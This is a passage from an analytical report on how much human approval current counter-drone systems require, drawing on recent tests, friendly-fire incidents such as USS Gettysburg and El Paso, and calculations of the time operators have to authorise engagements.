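Early official accounts differ on how finished the software was. When the task force announced a $5.2 million purchase in February 2026, Major Cole Price said that the software allowed the Bumblebee to identify, track and collide with other drones (DVIDS, *JIATF-401 Acquires Advanced Kinetic Counter-Drone System to Enhance Warfighter Lethality*, 2026). In April, 20 paratroopers tried prototypes at Fort Bragg. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, the task force's senior enlisted adviser, said in a Department of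 War article that the drone could lock on and engage by itself, but the article's photo captions describe autonomous target identification and interception as still under development.

Reporters could check some of this on 8 July, when soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment flew Bumblebees against target drones at Fort Benning. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) gives the most detailed account. A soldier can put the interceptor in a mode in which it holds its position while trying to lock onto a target. The onboard software then recognises and follows the target, and a new automatic speed control helps with the final approach, which Rowley called the hardest part for any operator to master. Operators still had to make small adjustments to the speed, so they helped fly the interceptor as well as choosing when to launch it.

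The Bumblebees brought target drones down, but the reporter also saw one lock onto a target at low altitude and then lose it, and several narrowly miss before hitting on a later attempt. An operator said the recognition software has more trouble with targets against trees than against blue sky. This matters because small drones often fly low. Janes doesn't give the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the interceptor can work but not how often it succeeds.

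Operators and Army officials thought the Bumblebee drone's autonomous targeting needed further development before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026). Rowley said the technology was "definitely not there yet". There was no formal verdict yet, as the evaluation team still had to recommend to Ross whether the Bumblebee should move to the next level of testing (Roaten, 2026, *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*). The Pentagon had signed a contract worth up to $500 million that covers the Bumblebee and two other drones, but had placed no orders under it.

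The published accounts do not say whether anyone approved each of the repeated passes separately. Official descriptions say that a collision disables both aircraft, but Janes describes Bumblebees hitting their targets and flying back to the launch point. If the interceptor can survive a collision, one launch could lead to attacks on several drones, and the soldier would need to specify which ones when giving permission.

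Scher (2026), in *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, writes that the drone tracks and intercepts autonomously "with operator oversight". The phrase might mean that a soldier can call off the attack, or only that a soldier watches the video. Scher also says the Bumblebee lets commanders protect sites without risking lives or property on the ground, but the target still falls, and an interceptor weighing up to nine kilograms may fall too.

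The Fort Benning operators were experienced, which Rowley said made it easier to judge the automation. But skilled pilots can also correct the software's mistakes, and for Rowley the Bumblebee's main selling point is that soldiers do not need to be experienced pilots. He wants novices to fly it in the next assessment. That test would also show more about human control, because a novice who relies on the software to make the interception may be slower to notice that it is following the wrong object.

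None of the accounts mentions birds or permitted drones that the Bumblebee was supposed to leave alone. The July event therefore tested whether the software could follow and hit a target that soldiers had chosen, but not whether it could be trusted to choose one itself.

### The Intelic test

Intelic, a Dutch software company, automated more of the sequence before launch when it tested its command software, Nexus, at a disused Dutch airbase in late September 2026. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems 'talk' on Ukraine's battlefield* (2026) describes a single mock attack. Nexus combined data from several companies' radars, cameras and other sensors and identified the incoming object as hostile. A reconnaissance drone then checked the object with image recognition. A person decided to launch the interceptor, which flew to the target using its own AI guidance.

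The reconnaissance drone is a sensible second check on the radar. But a mock enemy flown for a test is easy to classify as hostile, and image recognition cannot establish intent.

Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said that the process could be fully autonomous. In the test, software identified the target and a person decided to launch. Intelic has advertised operation without that human decision but not demonstrated it. Removing the person may take little engineering, because the software already sends everything needed for a launch to one control panel. However, one successful interception is not enough to show how often the software would launch at the wrong object.

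Another Intelic employee, Miel van den Brekel, had described the company's aims more modestly ten months earlier. According to IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025), Nexus offers predictable, low-level automation, and van den Brekel says the company wants to build trust before extending what the software does.

Intelic also gives a reason to use Nexus that does not involve taking people out of the process. Ukrainian units sometimes still pass on operational decisions by phone or chat app, and Anika Kempter, an engineer at the company, says that automation can save minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. This is a company claim, but if phone calls take up those minutes and approval takes seconds, automation can save most of the time while a person still gives approval. When someone cites a long delay as a reason for full autonomy,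 it therefore matters how much of the delay comes from the approval itself.

### Ukraine's interceptors

Ukraine has more combat experience with interceptor drones, but it has published little that lets outsiders check how autonomous they are. In 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that a developer in Brave1, the government's defence-technology accelerator, had automated 95% of the process of intercepting a Shahed. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*, the operator watches the targets move, selects one and orders the engagement. The system then guides the interceptor to the Shahed, recognises it and homes in. UNIAN's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* quotes Fedorov as saying that the operator selects a target and clicks once.

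On this account, a person approves each target and software flies the rest of the engagement. The 95% figure is not very informative, because it could refer to steps, time or workload. The choice of target falls within the other 5%. A system with much less automation could still let software engage without a person's approval.

Focus' *Неслись на 190 км/ч* (2026) quotes the same announcement but also gives a narrower description, in which the operator flies the interceptor close to the Shahed and only the last hundred metres are automatic. Fedorov's video shows the Shahed flying at 93 kilometres per hour and the interceptor at up to 192, with 200 to 700 metres between them. In a chase from behind at those speeds, closing the last hundred metres would take less than four seconds, and closing 700 metres would take about 25. Automatic flight from launch would last longer, giving the operator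 more time to notice a mistake but also more time for the interceptor to pick up another object.

Officials say the interceptor has been tested in combat. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* says that no independent technical evaluation is public and that the interceptor's accuracy is hard to verify from outside. It also says that jamming, decoys, civilian aircraft and friendly drones could make autonomous interception harder. According to the article, operators still decide which drone to engage, although its headline and summary say that the drones hunt Shaheds alone and without human control.

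Serhii Beskrestnov, a government adviser, told UNIAN that interceptor drones were bringing down about 50% of Shaheds, up from 10% the previous winter. The rise is encouraging for interceptors as a whole, but the figure covers both the automated model and interceptors that people steer, so it can't be used as the automated model's success rate.

Many interceptors also depend on a working link after launch. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* reports an Institute for the Study of War assessment that many of Ukraine's interceptors need Starshield, a US military satellite service, to engage Russia's faster jet-powered drones. While the service was disrupted between 14 and 24 October 2026, Ukraine's interception rate against those drones fell from 77% to about 74%. A change that small over ten days could have other causes. Still, the dependence suggests that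 those interceptors cannot yet work entirely on their own, whether the link carries a pilot's commands or updates on the target's position.

Some companies claim more autonomy for their systems. RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (July 2026) presented LITAVR as the world's first fully autonomous interceptor of the helicopter type, able to take off and chase a target by itself. This is an advertised claim about flight, and a person may still have to select the target before the interceptor takes off.

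Much of Kyiv's defence remains far more manual. *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports on two days spent with units outside the capital in October. In one three-man team, a command post passes on a drone's direction, height and distance, and the soldiers must find the drone with thermal-imaging equipment. Their truck-mounted machine gun has a targeting system, but the gunner still works out how far ahead of the drone to aim. The team may fire only within assigned sectors, to protect civilians and friendly aircraft, and a soldier looks at each target and pulls the trigger.

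### Software that chooses the effector

Ai-Petri, a Ukrainian command system, is designed to divide targets among crews and effectors. The software is in experimental use in Kyiv, Odesa and Zaporizhzhia, according to Obozrevatel's *Стратегическое решение*, which cites an interview with a special-forces soldier, call sign Skif, who helped to develop it. It combines data from several sources, assigns effectors to targets, and reassigns them when a target goes down or a new one appears. Skif says that without coordination, several crews may attack one drone while nobody attacks another.

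Ai-Petri also divides up radio frequencies, because jammers that work independently can disrupt one another and Ukraine's own interceptors. The usual assignment formula ignores this interference, even though a jammer may reduce an interceptor's chance of success to almost zero.

The developers plan to have AI recognise a drone's radio signals and choose the countermeasure automatically, a task that can take a person minutes. They say that operators and commanders will keep control. As described, the software already recommends or allocates effectors but does not yet choose the countermeasure automatically. Even so, an officer handling hundreds of tracks is unlikely to rework the software's plan for each one, so approving an engagement will often mean accepting the software's choice of effector.

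Ukraine is also using AI gun turrets. Focus lists Sky Sentinel turrets, operating in Kharkiv region, among the autonomous air-defence systems that Fedorov announced. A turret that aims and fires by itself would be the closest land equivalent of Phalanx, but the label "autonomous" does not show whether a person must approve the shot.

Indrajaal, an Indian company, explicitly offers to remove human approval of each engagement. Its guide, *Autonomous Counter-Drone Systems Explained*, says that the company's SkyOS software classifies threats and chooses among jamming, false navigation signals, cyber takeover and physical interception, while a person supervises and steps in for "escalation decisions". The guide doesn't explain whether that person has time to veto a shot or only reviews what has happened.

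The guide also gives no date, place or result for any engagement or test. It is good evidence that such a system is on offer, but not that any buyer has used it in that way. A customer could install the same software and require approval for everything except tracking. The guide also claims that jamming and similar methods carry no kinetic risk in cities, although jammed drones can crash.

Vendors often claim more than they have demonstrated. Shield AI (2026), a US company, says its Hivemind software can sense, decide and act independently within limits set by an operator. In the Spanish flight tests it announced in June, Hivemind flew the Hornet, an interceptor made by Destinus, through its final manoeuvre "on operator command". The tests also followed a mission plan for a different aircraft, which attacks ground targets. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the Hornet can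 catch a drone or choose which one to attack.

### Who makes each decision

The table covers each system as its users or makers describe it. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions do not settle the point.

| System | Identifies the target | Permits the engagement | Chooses the effector | Steers or aims | Can abort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Software | Crew, in advance | Nobody: one gun | Software | Crew, if there is time | Demonstrated |
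| Iron Dome | Software | Probably an operator | Nobody: one type of interceptor | Software | Unclear | Launches demonstrated; human role officially stated |
| Bumblebee V2 | Soldiers with sensors; software recognises the target in flight | Soldier, at launch | Soldier | Software, with help from the soldier | Unclear: "operator oversight" | Demonstrated, with misses and lost tracks |
| Intelic's Nexus | Software, with a second check by drone | Person, at launch | Operator can select it | Software on the interceptor | Unclear | One test demonstrated; full autonomy advertised |
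| Interceptor tested near Kharkiv | Operator, then software | Operator | Operator | Software, for some or most of the flight | Unclear | Officially stated |
| Machine-gun team near Kyiv | Command post and soldiers | Command post and soldiers | Command post | Gunner | Soldiers, by ceasing fire | Demonstrated |
| Ai-Petri | Software combines the data | People | Software assigns; people keep control | Depends on the effector | Unclear | Advertised; in experimental use |
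| Indrajaal's SkyOS | Software | Software, within preset limits | Software | Unclear | Supervisor, possibly | Advertised |

One of these systems, the Phalanx gun on the ship Jarrett, has a documented engagement in which nobody approved the particular target. It fired at chaff in 1991. The crew had given permission in advance by setting the gun to engage automatically. The evidence is fairly good, with a known date, named ships and visible damage, but no drone was involved.

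No public account describes a current counter-drone system engaging a target without human permission. People chose the targets or ordered the launches at Fort Benning, at the Dutch airbase and, according to Fedorov, near Kharkiv. The lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Armed forces rarely publish which mode a weapon was in, and a video of a drone being hit looks the same whether a soldier approved the shot or had switched the turret to automatic earlier.

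## What has happened when the wrong object was engaged?

Since December 2024, defenders watching for drones and missiles have shot down four friendly fighters, one friendly drone and, most probably, a party balloon. In each case the published evidence indicates that people decided to fire, and no autonomous system is known to have chosen any of the targets. But the people who fired lacked information that software in their place would also have lacked.

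The same four questions apply to each case: what the defenders misidentified, whether a person or software decided to fire, what information was missing, and whether anyone had to approve the shot.

### El Paso, February 2026

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, saying the closure would last ten days. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed a Mexican cartel drone and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized" (Michigan Public, 2026). The FAA lifted the closure after about eight hours, when the White House intervened, according to a Reuters report on the website of the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports 14 cancelled flights. NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’* describes officials in a neighbouring county emailing each other about how the closure would affect medical transports.

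Anonymous officials soon gave a different explanation. Earlier that week the Pentagon had allowed US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to use an anti-drone laser, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Aerospace News, citing other outlets, identifies it as AeroVironment's 20-kilowatt LOCUST and says that the Pentagon lent it and that CBP staff with military training operated it. The FAA and the Pentagon were due to discuss the risk to air traffic on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval, according to officials quoted by DW. *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites newspaper reports that a senior FAA lawyer had warned the Pentagon and CBP for days that the airspace would close unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. After a firing on 9 February, the Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

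The closure therefore seems to have been a response to the laser rather than a drone. The FAA may have misjudged the danger. Two government officials told The Intercept (2026) that FAA headquarters had misunderstood the risk, or that someone had explained it badly.

Accounts also differ on what the laser hit. A US official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that CBP thought it was shooting down a cartel drone but that the object now appeared to be a mylar party balloon. In ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026), one of two sources with direct knowledge also called it a balloon. One official told The Intercept that the laser might have damaged a cartel drone, and another said it had destroyed a balloon. They may have been describing separate firings. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*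 (2026) states that the laser did not hit a target. A balloon is the best-supported answer, but it rests on anonymous sources, not an official finding.

If it was a balloon, the operators may have been able to recognise it. A reporter who had visited the laser's developers told Texas Standard that the aiming optics are very good, and guessed that the agents knew what they were shooting at. He also passed on the Army's explanation that adversaries sometimes use such balloons as decoys. If the agents knew it was a balloon, any misjudgement was about its purpose, which the optics could not show.

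People operated the laser, and the Pentagon had given CBP permission to use it in an area, but the published accounts do not describe a separate approval for each target. The FAA had not agreed to its use. The FAA would have checked whether any aircraft might be in the beam's path, rather than whether the object was a drone. Correctly identifying the object would not have shown that the path was clear.

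### Fort Hancock, two weeks later

A second laser hit a government drone. Fortune (2026) reported that the US military shot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, on 26 February (some accounts say the day before), and that lawmakers said it belonged to CBP. *US military shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* (Arab News, 2026) reported that congressional aides called it an accident. The FAA responded by closing more airspace.

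In this case the object was a drone, and the mistake was judging it to be a threat. CBP had not told the Pentagon that it was flying a drone there, according to DroneXL's summary of what four officials told the New York Times. A sharper camera or a better classifier would probably not have helped, because smugglers, hobbyists and border agencies can all fly the same model.

The agencies said in a joint statement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon's Laser Brings Down Its Own Border Drone in Texas*, that the drone was "operating within military airspace". Judging a drone by where it flies is procedural identification, which works only if everyone with a legitimate reason to fly there has told the people guarding the airspace. Broadcasting the drone's identity would also have helped, but an agency that watches smugglers has reason not to reveal where its drones are. Sharing a flight list privately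 with the laser crew would have avoided that problem.

No published account suggests that software chose to fire. The military had to formally notify the FAA, the air-traffic regulator, of any counter-drone action, but this could not reveal whose drone it was unless the FAA knew. Someone at the laser evidently had permission to fire. Asking that person to confirm again would have produced the same answer, because they would have had the same information, but a call to CBP might have led to a different one.

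CBP and the military had each made a mistake within a month. CBP fired a military laser at El Paso without reaching agreement with the FAA, and the military fired on CBP at Fort Hancock. US Senator Duckworth (2026) wrote to the inspectors general of three departments on 13 March, asking them to investigate both incidents. The Department of War's inspector general has identified more than 20 internal documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States, and found that some of their requirements contradict one another. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the FAA had arranged joint laser tests in New Mexico.

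### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The US Navy has published a far more detailed account of a mistake in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the carrier's group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for another cruise missile.

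Two electronic systems should have prevented this. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. Link 16 is a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. According to the Navy investigation described by Air Force Times (2025), both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was faulty.

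Not knowing about the fault may have mattered more than the fault itself. Suppose a working IFF system gets an answer from 99 of every 100 friendly jets, and missiles never answer. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, so a crew that had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of a missile from 50% to 99%. If the system is broken and nothing answers, silence is equally likely from either, and the probability should stay at 50%. A crew that believes a broken system is working will still raise it to 99%, and so will any software that uses the same input.

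Other sources of information were also poor. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". An aircraft approaching a carrier also descends toward it, roughly as an attacking missile might.

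The ship's main combat system, Aegis, automates much of the work of tracking objects and controlling weapons, but the Gettysburg's captain decided to fire. Per-target approval was therefore in place, but it failed to prevent the mistake. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available to him, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that the crew relied too heavily on what the ship's systems displayed. Software contributed to the mistake by supplying bad information. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

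The investigators' criticism went well beyond the captain. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for crew members speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. A better approval procedure on the ship would not have fixed most of these problems.

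There was also very little time to correct the first mistake. Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. on the investigators' clock. At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later, too late to prevent the second launch. An order within 30 seconds might have prevented it.

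The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired on it. Mistakes caught in time seldom lead to a public investigation, so accidents alone cannot show how often an approval step works. They show only that it can fail when the person giving approval misunderstands the situation.

### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E Strike Eagles went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The cause is not well established. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on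 5 October, still lists all three as destroyed by friendly fire.

Later reports point to a crewed aircraft, although "air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident, who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 might have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, writes that experts who studied images of the incident concluded that an F/A-18's missile hit at least one of the jets, but that public information still does not fully explain the misidentification.

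If this account is right, a pilot decided to fire, and no autonomous system chose the targets. Nobody has published what the pilot thought the F-15Es were. It is also not known whether the American jets had their transponders on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot interrogated them, or whether a ground controller approved the shots.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air-defence mission should first interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, fly close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. Even then, he said, an aircraft that is merely flying has shown no hostile intent. Because all six people survived, he thought the missiles were probably heat-seeking, had small warheads and came from behind. Such missiles usually have a fairly short range, so the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to identify the aircraft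 by eye. Six American soldiers had died in a drone attack on a port in Kuwait the day before, and a defender who expects another attack may feel there is no time for a second check.

Three losses in one incident also show a weakness of approving targets one at a time. If one pilot fired three missiles, the three decisions to engage were hardly independent, because someone who has mistaken one aircraft in a formation for an enemy will probably make the same mistake about the others. Asking the pilot to approve each missile separately would have slowed the attack a little without adding any information. A controller with access to the American flight plans might have prevented all three losses.

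### The New Jersey sightings, 2024

People also misidentify ordinary objects when there is no attack. In November and December 2024, residents of New Jersey and neighbouring states reported thousands of drones at night. The Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the FAA and the Defense Department said jointly in mid-December that the sightings included lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, as well as aeroplanes, helicopters and stars that people had mistaken for drones. The FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads.

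That is about 2%. The other 98% were not necessarily aeroplanes or stars, because the agencies did not publish a count for each kind of object, and some of the tips described real drones with permission to fly. In January 2025 the White House said that the FAA had authorised many of the New Jersey drones for research and other purposes. None of the agencies reported finding a hostile drone.

The observers misidentified the lights because they could not judge distance, not because software misled them. An airliner flying toward an observer at night can look like a hovering light, and nobody can tell the light's size or speed without knowing how far away it is. Radar and transponder signals would have identified many of these lights within seconds. The sightings also show the effect of a low base rate, since people looking for rare hostile drones mostly found aircraft and stars, which are always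 there.

No official counter-drone weapon engaged the reported objects, so the decision to investigate before firing did help. But the FBI's Newark office and the state police warned that some members of the public were pointing lasers at crewed aircraft they mistook for drones, and that someone might start shooting.

### How the harm varies by effector

The harm from a mistake depends partly on what is hit. The laser at Fort Hancock destroyed an aircraft with nobody on board. All eight people in the four lost fighters survived because they had ejection seats, which airliners do not have. All 290 people died on the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, as did all 176 on Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which Iranian air defences shot down in 2020.

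The effector matters as well, because each kind endangers different people and some remain dangerous after the operator has noticed the mistake.

| Effector | Who is in danger apart from the target | When an operator can still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Anyone nearby who depends on the same frequencies | Any time, by switching it off, though the drone may already be falling |
| Laser | Pilots and others in line with the beam; people under the drone | Until the airframe fails, usually after some seconds |
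| Gun | People where missed rounds land | Only before firing, or by cutting the burst short |
| Missile | People under the debris | Before launch, or in flight if the missile accepts an abort command |
| Interceptor drone | People under either aircraft | Until the point of no return |

Any effector that stops a drone in the air can make it fall. A drone flying at 45 miles per hour and 400 feet takes about five seconds to reach the ground if it loses all lift, and it can travel up to 100 metres forward as it falls. Air resistance shortens that distance, and wind can change it. An officer who wants the drone to land in an empty field therefore has to fire before the drone is over the field.

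**Stray rounds.** In 1991, shells from the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. A modern Phalanx fires up to 75 shells a second, so if a two-second burst puts five shells into a drone, the other 145 keep going. The version that protects bases on land fires shells that destroy themselves in the air, but the fragments still fall. Rifle bullets don't destroy themselves. A gun's danger zone therefore extends far beyond the target, and whether a shot is acceptable depends on what lies in the line of fire.

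A jammer may disrupt navigation and communications for people who have nothing to do with the target. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak by the time they arrive from orbit. A one-watt jammer ten kilometres away, with a clear line of sight and transmitting equally in all directions, produces a signal more than 10,000 times as strong at the receiver. An airliner's body shields its roof antenna from some of the jamming, and its crew have other ways to navigate, but a medical helicopter flying low in bad weather may have fewer alternatives. Jamming can also cut off police radios or the control links of permitted drones on the same band. This harm occurs even when the target is hostile, so an officer who approves a jammer needs to know who else is using the frequencies.

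**Laser danger to pilots.** A laser beam that misses a drone, or passes its edge, continues into the sky. The beam from a 20-kilowatt laser with an opening 30 centimetres wide, focused on a drone one kilometre away, would spread to about three metres wide ten kilometres beyond the drone. If nothing absorbed it on the way, it would still be nearly three times as intense as direct sunlight. An airliner at landing speed would cross it in about 0.04 seconds, but for the near-infrared light that many laser weapons use, even that exposure would be more than ten times the usual eye-safety limit. Near-infrared light is also invisible, so a pilot would not blink or look away.

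The risk from any one firing is small, because an aircraft would have to cross the laser's narrow beam while it is firing. But the operator cannot estimate that risk from even a sharp picture of the target. Before firing, the operator needs live air-traffic data or has to call the people who have it.

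## How many seconds does a person have to authorise an engagement?

A person has between a few seconds and several minutes to authorise an engagement, depending mainly on how far away the sensors detect the drone. That is often enough to approve one engagement, but when many drones arrive together, the operator has to divide that time among all of them.

### The deadline for one drone

Suppose a radar detects a drone at distance R, flying straight at a base at speed v. An interceptor launched from the base flies at speed u and must meet the drone no closer than distance m, to keep the explosion and debris away from people. The drone reaches that line after (R − m)/v seconds, and the interceptor needs m/u seconds to fly out to it. The latest launch time, counted from detection, is therefore:

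(R − m)/v − m/u, which equals (R − m(u + v)/u)/v

| | Attack drone | Small drone seen late |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance, R | 3,000 m | 1,000 m |
| Drone speed, v | 50 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Interceptor speed, u | 80 m/s | 40 m/s |
| Closest acceptable meeting point, m | 500 m | 200 m |
| Latest launch after detection | 44 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time left for a person if sensing and identification take 10 seconds | 34 seconds | 12 seconds |

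The speeds are realistic. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists the Shahed-136 at 115 miles per hour, about 51 metres per second. The interceptor that van Hamersveld and colleagues flew could reach about 40 metres per second. A Swedish company claims that its K100XR interceptor can exceed 220 miles per hour (98 metres per second), according to TechSpot's *Swedish startup unveils foot-long drone-killing interceptor that can exceed 220 mph*.

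The detection distances are fairly pessimistic. Most radars at the US bases that Pettyjohn and Campbell studied in the Middle East had a range of about four miles, and the best reached 12. Detecting the attack drone at four miles would give a person about 100 seconds, and detecting it at 12 miles would give six minutes. But militants flew some drones less than 100 feet above the ground and used the terrain to hide them, so radars often first detect drones at less than their nominal range.

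The report also states that a four-mile range left defenders less than a minute for the whole engagement. At the speeds it lists, that is roughly right only for the fastest drone, which flies at 230 miles per hour. A Shahed-136 takes about two minutes to cover that distance.

At short range, the time a person has depends heavily on the drone's speed. If the small drone flew at 20 metres per second, near the top of the typical range in the JIATF-401 handbook, a person would have 25 seconds instead of 12. If the attack drone flew at 230 miles per hour, a person would have about eight seconds instead of 34.

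A defender may also want time for a second attempt. If it takes three seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed the attack drone, the first launch has to come about 15 seconds earlier, which leaves the person about 19 seconds. The formula assumes the drone flies straight and the interceptor reaches full speed immediately, so real deadlines may be shorter.

### How long an approval takes

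*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) reports how long people took to do a similar task on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on an object, read details such as its speed, height and origin, and followed a decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. This took 9 to 15 seconds on average in preliminary trials. The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might be faster. However, the first main experiment excluded ten of its 28 participants because they completed less than 55% of their tasks, so its results come from the faster people.

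In another experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. The researchers set these limits, so they do not measure how long people need.

The calculations below assume five seconds per approval, for a person checking an identification that software has already made. Checking should be quicker than working through a decision tree, but five seconds may not be enough to catch a mistake.

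Soldiers have met such deadlines in combat. The US Army's 2nd Brigade Combat Team, 10th Mountain Division, had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone, and did all of this by hand. It shot down 93 of about 115 drones between October 2023 and February 2024, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, although most of the soldiers involved were not air-defence specialists. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney said many of the ship's engagements in the Red Sea took 9 to 20 seconds.

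However, the drones the brigade faced came one or two at a time. In the largest attack, five Shahed-136s arrived 15 minutes apart, so the soldiers could finish with each one before the next appeared.

Much of the delay came from procedures and equipment rather than from the decision itself. At al-Tanf Garrison in Syria in October 2023, the rules required visual identification before anyone could engage. This took too long, and the first drone hit the base. The brigade later switched to a faster method, procedural identification, which relies on where and how a drone is flying. But militants had learned to fly their drones along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing, where this method is least reliable.

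The software was also slow to use. Soldiers had to work through as many as 14 menus and clicks before firing an interceptor. At one second each, that alone would use up the 12 seconds available for the small drone. A Honeywell Aerospace manager quoted in Military Times' *Honeywell Aerospace’s counter-drone software unites data from multiple sensors into one* (2026) said that operators of some systems have to watch six to eight screens. Honeywell sells software that combines them, so it has a commercial interest in presenting this as a problem, but the brigade also complained about having to monitor several interfaces.

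Communications can take even longer. In exercises run by the research institute RAND and the Pentagon's former counter-drone office, one controller at Pearl Harbor waited nine minutes for imagery that should have arrived in ten seconds, according to Defense-Aerospace's *RAND and Joint Counter‑UAS Office Run Six Exercises on Homeland Drone Defense*. Removing the approval step would not have shortened that wait.

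### Twenty drones at once

If 20 attack drones arrive together, one operator who takes five seconds per approval can authorise engagements against six of them in 34 seconds. Against 20 small drones detected late, the same operator can authorise two. The number of engagements that operators can authorise is the time available divided by the time per approval, rounded down, and multiplied by the number of operators.

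| Arrangement | Attack drones cleared, of 20 | Small drones cleared, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 5 seconds per approval | 6 | 2 |
| One operator, 14 seconds per approval | 2 | 0 |
| One operator, 2 seconds per approval | 16 | 5 |
| Four operators, 5 seconds per approval | 20 | 8 |
| One operator, detection at twice the distance | 18 | 9 |
| One operator, drones in groups of five, a minute apart | 20 | 8 |

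These figures assume that sensors identify all the drones at the same time and that an interceptor is ready for every drone approved for engagement. With several operators, the software also has to give each one different tracks, or two people may spend their time on the same drone.

False tracks also use up the operator's time. Older radars at the American bases showed dozens of them. If the screen shows 20 attack drones and 20 false tracks in no particular order, the operator can still check only six, and about three of those will be drones.

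The spacing of an attack can matter as much as its size. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's planning exercise about a war over Taiwan, one attack consisted of three groups of six propeller-driven drones, spaced two minutes apart. With the detection distance and speeds used here for the attack drone, one operator could approve all 18 engagements. Another attack in the exercise used a coordinated swarm of about 220 drones, which would take more than 18 minutes to approve one at a time.

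Recent military exercises have used numbers of drones between these extremes. Soldiers at Project Flytrap in Lithuania sometimes sent tens of drones at once (Military Times, *No sound of silence*, 2026). The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise in September 2026 included swarms of 50 and 100 (GSMinfo, *Армія США випробувала дрон-носій, який запускає безпілотники в повітрі*, 2026, a Ukrainian news report). At the 2025 Cobra Gold exercise in Thailand, about a dozen drones attacked troops defended by a four-person team with a handheld jammer, and some got through (Dayton Daily News, *US soldiers test Dronebuster prototype during mock battle in Thailand*). An Army trainer there said it was hard to identify drones and to get the jammer operator into the right place, so slow approval may not have been the cause. None of these accounts gives the time people took to authorise an engagement.

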